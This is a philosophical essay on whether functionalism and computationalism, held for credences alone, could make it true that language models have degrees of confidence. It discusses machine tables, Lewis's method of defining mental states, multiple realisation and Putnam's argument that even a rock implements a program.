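# Functionalism and Computationalism about Mental States in Artificial Systems, and Whether They Can Be Held for Credences Alone

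## What are credences, and what does it mean to realise a mental state?

Researchers who test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often report how confident a model is in its answers, for example that it is 75% confident that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence, and they usually take credences to be mental states that help to explain what a person does. Two theses in the philosophy of mind would together allow a machine to be in such a state. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other states. Computationalism is the view that the functional organisation of a mind, or of some part of it, is computational. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask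 what would make the statement about the model's confidence true, and they offer these two theses as the simplest way to explain how it could be.

A researcher can estimate a model's credence, such as 75%, in three ways. The first is to ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and take the percentage in the reply. The second is to ask a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers. If 40 of them are "David Fincher" and the rest are Sofia Coppola or Quentin Tarantino, the estimate is about 40%. The third is to ask whether the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club" is true or false and read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". These estimates are useful because two models can get the same score on a test while one is much less sure of its answers than the other.

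### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. It first turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every vector based on other tokens in the sequence. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), this is how a model can register that "it" refers to the class in "The student chose the class because it was easy". From the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities,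 which is called sampling, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the whole computation again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the program may pick "David" and then "Fincher". If "David" had a probability of 0.9, and "Fincher" had a probability of 0.95 after "David", the two-word answer had a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model, which developers set by training. An algorithm changes these numbers gradually, over an enormous body of text, so that the model predicts the next token better. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings then makes the model usable as a chatbot.

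Keeling and Street think that researchers who talk about a model's confidence mean more than its next-token probabilities. Researchers attribute confidence to models about who directed a film, for example, and that is a claim about the world, not about which token follows another. They also want a model's percentages to be more than a useful signal, which engineers could tune until the claims marked at 80% turn out true 80% of the time, whatever produces the number. Many of them say that they want honest models, and they point out that a model could get its percentages right by imitating a person whose percentages are right. This worry makes little sense unless the model has some confidence of its own to report honestly.

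So most of the researchers mean these statements literally, but they could still be wrong. If no language model has credences, every statement of this kind is false, however careful the measurement behind it. The dispute is part of a larger one between what *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) calls inflationists, who accept at least some attributions of mental states to language models, and deflationists, who are more sceptical and often warn of misplaced trust.

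### Credence and outright belief

To believe something, in the philosopher's sense, is to take it to be so. On the traditional picture, a person can only believe a proposition, disbelieve it, or withhold judgement. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson uses an everyday example to suggest that this leaves something out. Jackson believes that a trip to the gym will happen later today and that the sun will rise tomorrow. Both are outright beliefs, but Jackson's confidence is around 0.8 in the first and 0.9999 or more in the second. A credence is a degree of confidence, which philosophers usually represent by a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Rudolf Carnap was among the first to use "credence" as a technical term, for the degree of belief that people actually have, as revealed by their behaviour under uncertainty.

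Representing credences as numbers can make them look tidier than they are. Early theorists assumed that anyone's credences must obey the laws of probability. According to Jackson, epistemologists have mostly abandoned this assumption and now allow that real credences can be vague, irrational or inconsistent with one another. Someone might be 0.7 confident that it will rain and, on another occasion with the same evidence, 0.5 confident that it will stay dry. That person is making a mistake but still has credences. Likewise, inconsistent percentages from a language model would not by themselves prove that it has no credences.

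Philosophers disagree about how credence and belief are related. Some hold that to believe a proposition is just to have a high enough credence in it, though they differ on whether "high enough" means 1, some fixed figure below 1, or a figure that depends on what is at stake. Others hold that a credence is a belief about probability, so that to have a credence of 0.5 in heads is to believe that the probability of heads is 0.5. This has the awkward result that a creature without the concept of probability could not be more or less sure of anything. Still others think that we have both attitudes and that neither reduces to the other. The choice affects what one would look for in a machine. If belief is high credence, a machine with credences could have beliefs without needing a further kind of state, whereas if credences are beliefs about probability, it would need beliefs before it could have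 any credences.

### Attitudes and experiences

Credences are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at propositions. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of doubting that New York City will exist in four hundred years. Someone who hopes that it will exist then has a different attitude to the same proposition.

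The pain of a stubbed toe, by contrast, is a phenomenal state, meaning that there is something it is like to be in it. Without that feeling, it is hard to see what would be left to call a pain. It is much less clear that attitudes such as belief depend on feeling. An adult believes a vast number of things but can consciously think about only a few at a time. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and is presumably still surer of that than of next week's weather, although nothing in the sleeper's experience corresponds to either. Some philosophers tie belief to a disposition to feel conviction, so the separation between attitudes and feeling is open to challenge, but it is initially plausible enough to take seriously.

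It also matches how opinion on language models has divided. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. They find no consensus on whether the models have attitudes such as belief, with positions ranging from calling the idea a category error to accepting it outright. Anyone who wants to say that a model is fairly sure about Fincher, without saying that it feels anything, has to be able to separate the question of belief from the question of consciousness.

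### Realisation, and the rival theories of mind

How could the same kind of mental state turn up in a brain and in a computer? Hard drives are a useful comparison. One drive may be plastic and another steel, and one may use magnetic tape where the other uses lasers. They are both hard drives because of what they do for the computer, which is to store information and return it on demand. Philosophers would say that the two mechanisms realise the same kind of thing. In the case of minds, a realiser is the physical state that plays a given functional role in a particular system. (Metaphysicians are still arguing about what exactly the relation of realising amounts to.)

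Multiple realisability is the possibility that one kind of mental state has physically different realisers in different systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses memory as its example. Humans remember using the hippocampus, bees remember using the mushroom bodies, which are quite different structures, and a silicon chip might one day perform the same function. Water, by contrast, is not multiply realisable, since all water is H2O and nothing else is water. The distinction between actual and merely possible realisers also matters. Hilary Putnam, who brought the idea of multiple realisability into the philosophy of mind in 1967, appealed to both kinds to argue that pain could not be a single kind of brain state.

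Some supposed examples of multiple realisation are doubtful on closer inspection. In one well-known experiment, scientists redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see to some extent. This looked like one capacity with two different realisers. Sceptics replied that the capacity was not quite the same, because the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that the realiser was not so different either, because their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of visual cortex. A good example needs the same mental state or capacity to be realised in relevantly different physical ways. Language models obviously differ from people physically, so the hard part is showing that the mental state is the same. As Keeling and Street put it, the claim is that models have credences, the same kind of state that people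 have, and not "schmedences", a different state that resembles credences in certain respects.

The main alternatives to functionalism give different answers about what a machine would need to have mental states. Dualism is the view that mind and body are fundamentally different kinds of things, and its modern defenders often mean that mental properties exist in addition to physical ones. In a 2020 survey cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), 22% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards dualism about consciousness, against 51% for materialism, the view that the mind is physical. A dualist about credences could know everything about a model's circuits and still not know whether the model had credences.

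Philosophical behaviourism holds that to talk about someone's mental states is to talk about how that person is disposed to behave. On this view, a machine that behaved in the right ways would have credences whatever went on inside it. The standard difficulty is that no belief leads to any particular behaviour on its own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes that it will rain but leaves the umbrella at home because Gene likes singing in the rain. Many economists nevertheless hold a behaviourist view of credences, treating them as numbers that one derives from a pattern of choices.

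The identity theory says that mental states are states of the brain, in the way that lightning is an electric discharge. We discover such identities through science rather than by reflecting on the meanings of words, so the theory can be true even though "pain" and "brain process" mean different things. But if each type of mental state is a particular type of neural state, a system without neurons seems unable to share our beliefs or credences, however similar its organisation is to ours. Functionalism avoids this consequence because it requires only that some state of the system play the right role.

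### The restricted thesis

Functionalism and computationalism are usually presented as theories of the whole mind. In that general form, they combine to make computational functionalism, the view that mental states, including pains, are computational states. Many people who would readily say that a computer could be 75% confident of something will not want to accept this general view. They can instead hold the restricted thesis, which accepts functionalism and computationalism for credences and makes no commitment about other mental states. Someone who holds it can deny that a digital machine could ever feel pain, or can leave the matter open. Keeling and Street hold that either position is consistent with the restricted thesis.

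Even if the restricted thesis is consistent, it may be hard to defend. The reasons for accepting functionalism about credences might be equally good reasons for accepting it about pain, or the best objections to functionalism about pain might also count against it for credences. Perhaps nothing has a credence unless it also has some other mental state, such as a desire or a conscious experience. In that case, we could not settle the question about credences before considering other mental states.

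Even if the thesis is correct, there may be no artificial system that meets its conditions for having credences. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether it helps an observer predict how the model will respond to new prompts. They find that highly capable models "are usefully described as holding beliefs". This gives some support to the view that the models have credences, but a description can be useful for prediction without picking out an inner state that has a causal role. The restricted thesis requires such a state.

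## What does functionalism say a mental state is?

Functionalism took its modern form in the 1960s, when Putnam compared minds with computing machines. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, not a physical or chemical state of its brain. Putnam intended this as an empirical hypothesis, like the hypothesis that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, and not as a definition of the word "pain".

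The model for a functional state is a state in a machine table. A machine table covers every combination of a state and an input and, for each one, gives an output and a next state. The standard example comes from Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a paper from 1978. A machine sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has two states, S1 and S2, and this is its complete table:

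| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nickel goes in** | No output; go to S2 | Coke comes out; go to S1 |
| **Dime goes in** | Coke comes out; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel come out; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer puts in a nickel. Nothing comes out, and the machine goes to S2. If the customer then adds a dime, the machine gives a Coke and five cents change and returns to S1. The same coin has different results at different times, so a correct description of the machine has to mention its internal states as well as the coins and outputs.

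But what is S1? The table contains no information about levers or circuits. All it gives us is what S1 does, and part of what S1 does is to lead to S2, which we also know only by what it does. This looks circular, but we can define both states at once. A machine is in S1 if and only if it has two states, P and Q, such that:

- in P, a nickel yields nothing and a move to Q, while a dime yields a Coke and no change of state;
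- in Q, a nickel yields a Coke and a move to P, while a dime yields a Coke, a nickel and a move to P;
- the machine is now in P.

The definition of S2 is the same except that its last line is "the machine is now in Q". Neither definition uses the names "S1" and "S2", so neither is circular. They mention only coins, drinks and the existence of two suitably related states, and almost anything could serve as those states. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, points out that the parts of such a machine could even be scattered around the world and communicate by radio.

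The claim that a drinks machine's state S1 is the desire for a dime, and S2 the desire for a nickel, gives a crude picture of functionalism. Nobody thinks that a drinks machine wants anything, but functionalists make that sort of claim about the states of far more complicated systems.

### Putnam's hypothesis about pain

Putnam used a more flexible model, the probabilistic automaton. Its table gives probabilities for the various next states and outputs, whereas Block's gives just one of each. The inputs are sensory and the outputs are movements. A Description, in Putnam's technical sense, is a true statement that a system's states are related to one another, and to its inputs and outputs, as a particular machine table specifies. That table is the system's Functional Organization relative to the Description, and the state the system is in at a given moment is its Total State. Someone who knew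 an animal's Total State would know a good deal about what it was likely to do next, even if they knew nothing about its chemistry.

With these terms in place, the hypothesis has four parts:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton. (Putnam admits that this is empty, since everything is one under some description.)
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of the right kind. Putnam leaves the kind vague but suggests that it must include something like preferences, something like an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.
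3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind. This stops a swarm of bees from counting as one creature in pain.
4. For each Description of the right kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain exactly when it is receiving one of them. Presumably these are the signals from the damage sensors, and the organism must strongly prefer not to receive them.

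Putnam argued that identity theorists would have to find a physical-chemical state that is present in every creature in pain and absent from every creature that cannot feel pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of being in that state, as would any extraterrestrials that can feel pain. Putnam conceded that separate evolution could produce such a shared state, just as it gave octopuses and mammals eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cells. But identity theorists make their claim about every psychological state, so the theory is false if even one state, such as hunger, has different physical bases in octopuses and mammals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was such a case.

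Functional states look like better candidates because of how we recognise hunger and thirst. We call an animal thirsty only if it tends to look for something to drink and stops looking once it has drunk enough. Any animal we count as thirsty therefore seems to have roughly the right organisation, whatever its brain is like.

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, add that after an injury early in life, a right-handed person can come to use the right hemisphere for language. They also argue that, if psychological terms can apply to artefacts, someone could probably build a machine that resembled an organism psychologically but not physiologically. This second argument is fair against the identity theory, but it cannot help to show that machines have mental states, because it assumes that they could.

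### How good is the evidence for multiple realisation?

One early reply accepts Putnam's facts but denies that they refute the identity theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that David Lewis argued in 1969 that a mental state is identical to a physical state relative to a kind of creature. Pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. Physicists already accept that temperature is one microscopic property in a gas and a somewhat different one in a solid. Block answers that this leaves out what we most wanted to know, which is what a dog's pain and a person's pain have in common that makes them both pains.

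Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro question whether supposed cases of multiple realisation are real. In their 2016 book they ask what would count as a real case, and the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) illustrates their answer with watches. A digital watch and an analogue watch are different realisations of the same kind of thing. Two analogue watches with minute hands of different lengths are not, since such small variations occur within any kind. A digital watch and an hourglass don't count either, presumably because an hourglass is not a watch. Polger and Shapiro find that the usual examples from brain plasticity, artificial intelligence and convergent evolution often fail to meet this standard.

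The octopus example might fail because, as William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999, philosophers tend to describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. Human and octopus nervous systems differ a great deal when described finely, but then their pains probably differ too. If we describe the pains coarsely enough that they may be the same, the relevant features of the nervous systems may be the same at that level as well. Mental states and nervous systems must be described at the same level of detail for the comparison to show anything.

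This does not rule out every example. Polger and Shapiro themselves accept that the compound eyes of insects and the camera-like eyes of mammals are different realisations. *The Multiple Realization Book*, a review for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, suggests that the test may be at fault. A standard based on watches and other artefacts may be bad at finding the cases that occur in nature.

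A defender of Putnam might say that if a silicon creature could possibly be in pain, then pain is not identical to a brain state, even if no such creature ever exists. Polger and Shapiro are not persuaded by such thought experiments. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Multiple Realization Book* quotes their remark that "stories about Commander Data are not data", which refers to the android in *Star Trek*. In the Brains Blog's *Evidence and Modality*, they argue that a lack of actual cases should make the possibility harder to establish. Yet most philosophers treat multiple realisation as obvious. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) suspect that this is because people think of the mind as a computer and know that one program can run on many kinds of hardware.

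Polger and Shapiro seem right that a few remarks about octopuses do not establish much. If so, functionalism loses some of its best-known support, but that does not make it false. A credence could be whatever state plays a certain role even if the same neural mechanism had played that role in every animal that has ever lived. For the same reason, examples from animals cannot settle whether machines have credences.

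### Why a mental state is not a total machine state

The drinks machine is always in exactly one of its states, but a person can be hungry, have a sore foot and believe that it is Tuesday, all at the same time. This is a problem for the simplest theory of mind based on machine tables, which identifies each type of mental state with one state in the organism's table. Putnam's hypothesis about pain differs slightly from this theory, since it identifies pain with receiving certain inputs while having the right organisation. But according to Block, Putnam came close to the simple theory in the 1967 paper and defended a version of it in lectures.

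Block and Fodor argued that the simple theory cannot be right, because what a person does at a given moment may depend jointly on what they are feeling and thinking, and a single automaton can be in only one state at a time. One could try modelling a person as several automata that run in parallel and communicate. The MIT lecture handout *24.09 Minds and Machines* gives the example of a vending machine that is always in one "M" state and one "I" state. In M2 and I1, for instance, it responds to 25 cents by dispensing a Coke and going into M1 while remaining in I1. Converting a set of parallel automata into an equivalent single one, which is always possible, does not rescue the simple theory. Each state of the combined machine would correspond to a bundle of mental states, such as being hungry and sore and believing that it is Tuesday, and no state would correspond to hunger.

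Even if we allow parallel automata, machine tables distinguish mental states too finely. Two states in a machine table are different if they lead to different outputs, or to the same outputs with different probabilities. Suppose you usually say "damn" when you stub your toe and your friend usually says "darn". By this standard, you and your friend have different types of pain. Any state that leads to your pain then also differs from the corresponding state in your friend, because it has a different successor, and so on back through the table. The two of you could end up with no mental states in common.

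Beliefs are especially hard to represent in a machine table. The table is a finite list, but apart from limits of memory and lifespan, there seems to be no end to the things a person could believe: that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6, and so on. A list also cannot capture how beliefs are related. The belief that it is cold and wet is related to the belief that it is cold, but the table defines no sense in which S1 is part of S2. Block and Fodor also worry that two states could play the same role but feel different. If that objection worked, it would threaten functionalism in general.

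Block and Fodor's other objections do not refute functionalism. They distinguish the states listed in a machine's table from its computational states, which include anything we can specify in terms of its inputs, outputs and listed states. For example, having just completed a computation 372 steps long is a computational state, although no table would list it. Mental states could be computational states in this broader sense. Someone looking for a language model's confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* would therefore do better to look for a feature that many of the model's total states share than to expect to find it in the total state at some moment.

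### Lewis's method

Functionalists needed a way to define many states together without assuming that a mind is in only one of them at a time. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, supplied the method that most of them now use, and introduced it with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they understand the story. X is whoever did the things that X does in it. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did what the story says X, Y and Z did, and no other trio did, then X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

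Lewis treats mental terms like the names in such a story. He first writes down a theory that connects mental states with their causes and effects. He then replaces each mental term with a variable and says that there are states that satisfy the theory. This claim is called the theory's Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Finally, he defines each mental state as the one that occupies its place in the theory's pattern of causes and effects.

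Block has a toy theory with just two states, pain and worry. According to this theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Put x₁ for pain and x₂ for worry, and write ∃ for "there is a state". The Ramsey sentence is:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ (skin damage causes x₁ & x₁ causes x₂ & x₁ causes "Ouch" & x₂ causes a wrinkled brow)

If we abbreviate the part in brackets as T(x₁, x₂), the two definitions are:

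y is in pain if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ (T(x₁, x₂) & y is in x₁)

y is worried if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ (T(x₁, x₂) & y is in x₂)

Neither "pain" nor "worry" appears on the right-hand side, and y can be in both states at once. The same method works for a theory with a hundred mental terms, using a hundred variables.

Block notes that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "Ouch" and two internal states that satisfy this theory. Such a machine would not be in pain. This is a good objection to the toy theory, but functionalists reply that a serious theory would be far richer. Lewis wanted to include all the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states interact with one another, with stimuli and with behaviour. Since a few of these platitudes may be false, a creature's states only have to satisfy most of them. Lewis also suggests treating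 belief as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers, so the theory doesn't need a separate term for every possible belief.

The method also requires each role to have a single occupant. If two different trios fitted the detective's story equally well, Lewis thinks the names "X", "Y" and "Z" would not refer to anyone. The same could happen in a language model. Two sets of states might fit the theory of belief and confidence equally well but differ on how confident the model is in Fincher. On Lewis's account, neither would be the model's credence.

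### The role or its occupant?

Suppose that in humans the firing of certain nerve fibres, the C-fibres, plays the role of pain. Realiser functionalists, including Lewis, would then identify pain with the firing of C-fibres. For them, a functional definition is a description that we use to pick out a physical state. Role functionalists instead identify pain with the more abstract property of having some state or other that plays the role.

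Block compares the disagreement to one about carburettors. On the realiser view, the carburettor is the thing that mixes fuel and air, which may be one type of object in a Mercedes and another in a Ford. On the role view, what matters is the property of being a carburettor, which the two objects share. Lewis used realiser functionalism to argue for the identity theory. If pain is by definition whatever occupies a certain role, and physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies it, then pain is that neural state.

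Lewis's version of functionalism still allows machines to have mental states. Block (1996) explains in the encyclopedia entry *What is Functionalism?* that, for Lewis, the word "pain" can refer to a brain state in a human and a circuit state in a robot, just as "the winning number" refers to 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. The human and the robot would both *have pain*, and Lewis accepts that having pain is a functional property. A machine could have a credence of 0.75 under either version of functionalism. The two versions differ on whether the machine's credence is the same state as a person's or a different state that plays the same role.

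The choice also affects whether credences cause anything. If neural events fully explain why I wince, it is hard to see what the abstract property of having some state that plays the pain role could cause. The same worry would arise for a machine whose circuits fully explained its answer. Realiser functionalists can easily reply that the mental state is the neural or electronic state that causes the behaviour. Role functionalists have to say more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts, including Stephen Yablo's suggestion that a mental property stands to its physical realiser as red stands to scarlet. If drivers stop at a scarlet light, we would normally say that they stop because it is red, and we do not think that its being scarlet rules out this explanation.

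If pain is by definition a state that makes people wince, then saying that I wince because I am in pain may also be trivial. Some role functionalists answer that a state has many effects that are not part of its definition, and that informative explanations can draw on these. A defender of the restricted thesis can take either side, but should not claim both that credences are abstract role properties and that it is obvious how they cause behaviour.

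### Common sense or scientific psychology?

Lewis's method works for any theory that mentions mental states, so functionalists have to choose a theory. Lewis chose common sense. Others, whom Block calls psychofunctionalists, prefer whatever theory scientific psychology eventually arrives at. A psychologist studying memory, for example, might postulate a process of "trace decay" that causes forgetting and gets worse under stress. For a psychofunctionalist, anything that plays the role the true theory of memory gives to trace decay is trace decay, even if common sense has no concept of it.

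A machine can more easily meet common-sense definitions of mental states, because they leave out so much detail. The danger is that things without minds may meet them too, a fault that Block calls liberalism. Psychofunctionalism runs the opposite risk of chauvinism, which means denying mental states to creatures that have them. Suppose psychologists discovered that people always become a little more confident in a claim when they hear it repeated. If this were part of the definition of confidence, a machine that ignored mere repetition could not be confident of anything. That seems a strange reason to deny that the machine has confidence, but some psychofunctionalists would accept the result because they think only creatures with a psychology similar to ours share our mental states.

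Which systems can have mental states also depends on how the theory describes inputs and outputs. Psychofunctionalists may describe them as signals in particular neurons, which would exclude every digital machine. Lewis describes them as sensory stimuli and motor responses, which is less restrictive but still hard to apply to a language model that takes in and produces text. Block imagines creatures whose limbs end in wheels, and gaseous beings that can sense and manipulate only gases. If such beings could have beliefs, a theory of belief should not require arms and legs, and it is not clear why it should require muscles of any kind.

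Both kinds of theory define mental states in terms of one another, which could be a serious problem for anyone who wants to be a functionalist about credences alone. If the theory that defines belief also includes pain, then a person who cannot feel pain may not satisfy it and so may have no beliefs, which is absurd. Lewis even writes that mental terms "stand or fall together". The usual reply is to require only an approximate fit with the theory, or to define each state using just the part of the theory that matters most to it. Both proposals are reasonable, but no one has said exactly how close the fit must be or which part of the theory matters most. Whether a machine without hunger, pain or fear has any credences could depend on the answers.

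## What makes a functional state a computational one?

Lewis's method defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects, and a causal role need not be computational. In 1965 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example of a valve lifter to explain what psychological theories are like. A valve lifter is whatever opens the valves that let fuel into a car engine's cylinders. The part that does this is a camshaft in some engines but not in others, so "valve lifter" is a functional term with more than one kind of realiser. Yet engines do not work by computing anything. If minds resemble engines in this respect, functionalism could be true even though computationalism is false.

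### Four combinations

Functionalism is a claim about what mental states are, while computationalism is a claim about how the system that has them works. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, holds that neither claim entails the other. That leaves four possible positions:

| | The system's organisation is computational | The system's organisation is not computational |
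|---|---|---|
| **Mental states are functional states** | Pain is a state of a probabilistic automaton, as Putnam proposed in 1967. | Being sure is whatever state evidence strengthens and makes an animal act without hesitation. A chemical that builds up in the blood, like steam in a boiler, plays this role. |
| **Mental states are not functional states** | The brain computes, and this explains behaviour, but what makes a state a pain is how it feels. | Pain is a particular kind of activity in nerve tissue, and brains no more compute than stomachs do. |

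Computationalism without functionalism is probably the least familiar of these. Someone who holds it can agree that computations in the brain explain why people wince, complain and reach for painkillers, but deny that being a step in such a computation is what makes a state a pain. Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software?* (2010), mentions the felt quality of a state and its content (what it is about) as the more plausible alternatives. Many scientists could accept this without changing their work. According to Piccinini, in *The Resilience of Computationalism*, they usually offer computation as part of the explanation of behaviour, and presuppose some other account of how states come to be conscious or to represent things.

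Neither thesis leads to the other without a further premise. Computationalism leads to functionalism if the nature of mental states is entirely computational, and functionalism leads to computationalism if every functional state is computational. Piccinini (2009), in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, considers both premises controversial and neither especially plausible. The engine seems to be a counterexample to the second, at least if that premise is about functional states in general.

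The distinction between functionalism and computationalism affects what counts as evidence against each. Paul Churchland argued in 2005 that functionalism is false because the brain is a network of many simple connected units rather than a classical computer. A classical computer works more or less like a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Even if Churchland is right about the brain, his argument threatens only the version of computationalism that says the brain is a classical computer. Functionalism does not specify how the brain is organised, so this discovery could not refute it.

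### How philosophers ran the two together

Fodor wrote in 2000 of a "widespread failure to distinguish" the computational programme in psychology from the functionalist programme in metaphysics, and gave Fodor's own 1968 paper as an example. Piccinini's 2004 paper reconstructs how the confusion arose. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that networks of neurons carry out computations, partly because a neuron either fires or does not, like a switch. Putnam took their theory seriously, and in 1960 drew an analogy between mental states and the states of a Turing machine. But Putnam did not yet think the human mind could have a machine table, because our mental states did not seem to form a closed causal system. In a 1962 lecture, Putnam defended functionalism, but still allowed that the functional organisation of a human being might be "something quite different and more complicated"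 than a machine table.

Putnam's 1967 paper describes minds as probabilistic automata. It contains no argument for this beyond the remark that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. Putnam's arguments against behaviourism and the identity theory do not require minds to be automata, and would equally support the view that minds have a non-computational functional organisation.

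Fodor's engine example was about parts and the jobs they do, but his later description of psychological theories in general made them sound more like machine tables, with internal states that lead to one another and to behaviour. By 1968 he was writing that the typical psychological theory is a list of instructions for producing behaviour. Piccinini objects that this does not fit the history of psychology, since neither Freud nor Skinner wrote lists of instructions.

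Piccinini rejects two assumptions that make functionalism seem to entail computationalism: that giving a functional analysis means writing a program, and that everything computes. A computer can simulate almost anything to some degree of accuracy, but simulating a hurricane's path on a computer does not show that the hurricane computes it. If minds were computational only in the sense in which everything is, we would learn nothing specific about minds from computationalism.

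None of this shows that computationalism is false, and Fodor gave a better argument for it in 1975. He started from the fact that thoughts tend to follow one another in ways that make sense given what they are about. Someone who believes that it is cold and wet, for example, may infer that it is cold. A machine can make the same inference by responding only to the shapes of symbols, if those shapes correspond to the symbols' meanings. Fodor thought that we have no other explanation of how a physical mechanism could do this. Whether or not that is still true, his argument is a reason to think that reasoning is computational, but it doesn't obviously apply to pain.

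### Bare functionalism and digital computers

Schwitzgebel points out in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that functionalism does not imply that a digital computer could have a mind if it ran the right program, though people sometimes say it does. Bare functionalism is functionalism on its own. Computational functionalism adds that having the right computational structure is enough for having a mind. Digital computational functionalism further adds that the computation is digital rather than, say, analogue.

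Schwitzgebel draws these distinctions for consciousness, but they also apply to credences. A bare functionalist can require concrete inputs and outputs. We might define a poison, roughly, as something that tends to sicken or kill whoever swallows it, and a computer model of a poison doesn't meet that definition by "killing" a modelled person. Likewise, a bare functionalist could say that a high credence in rain must tend to make its owner do something about actual rain, such as taking an umbrella or accepting a bet. On this view, a program that ran on a sealed server and exchanged only numbers with other programs would not have that credence, even if its states were related to one another exactly as a person's are. A computational functionalist would say that a program whose states were related in that way did have it. Bare functionalists can also hold that some of the relevant internal causal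 relations are not computational, as in the example of the chemical in the blood.

But a bare functionalist does not have to be sceptical about machines. An electric motor can do the job of a water wheel even though that job isn't defined in terms of electricity. Similarly, a state of a computer might play the causal role of a credence even if that role isn't defined in terms of computation. Attributing credences to a machine therefore requires less than the restricted thesis, which includes computationalism about credences. If the roles are computational, as computationalism holds, then any system that carries out the right computation is guaranteed to have the credences, whatever its materials or surroundings.

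### Could a rock run a program?

This guarantee is worth something only if there is a fact about which computations a physical system carries out. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and a computation that it really carries out implementation. On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if we can match its physical states to the states of the computation so that they occur in the same order. Putnam, who had by then given up functionalism, argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that this makes implementation far too easy. The argument goes roughly as follows:

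1. Take any automaton that has no inputs, and list the states it goes through during a run.
2. Take an ordinary object, such as a rock. Its surroundings constantly affect it through heat, light and gravity, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice during the period we are interested in.
3. Divide the period into as many intervals as the run has steps, and give a name to the physical states that the rock is in during each interval.
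4. Match the first of these to the first state on the list, the second to the second, and so on. If the automaton returns to an earlier state, match that state to "this physical condition or that one".
5. The rock now goes through all the automaton's states in the right order, and each of its physical states causes the next. So it implements the automaton.

Suppose a program starts with even odds that it will rain today and doubles the odds at each of two later steps. This is correct if each later step brings a new piece of evidence that is twice as likely if it will rain as if it won't. The odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1, so the credences are 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Over the same three steps, a second program turns a light on, off and on again, and a rock warms in the morning sun.

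| Time | Temperature of the rock | State of the rain program | State of the light program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10.0 °C | 1/2 | on |
| 9:01 | 10.1 °C | 2/3 | off |
| 9:02 | 10.2 °C | 4/5 | on |

If any matching will do, the rock has run both programs. For the second program, "on" means being at 10.0 °C or 10.2 °C. If having a credence of 4/5 in rain just meant being in the third state of the first program, then at 9:02 the rock would be 80% confident of rain. By the same method, we could have made it 80% confident of a drought.

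Whoever wrote the table worked out the credences first and then copied them in next to the temperatures. The rock only went through three different states in a row, which is all the simple account of implementation requires. Shagrir notes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that, if Putnam's conclusion were right, a human being and a rock would have the same functional organisation.

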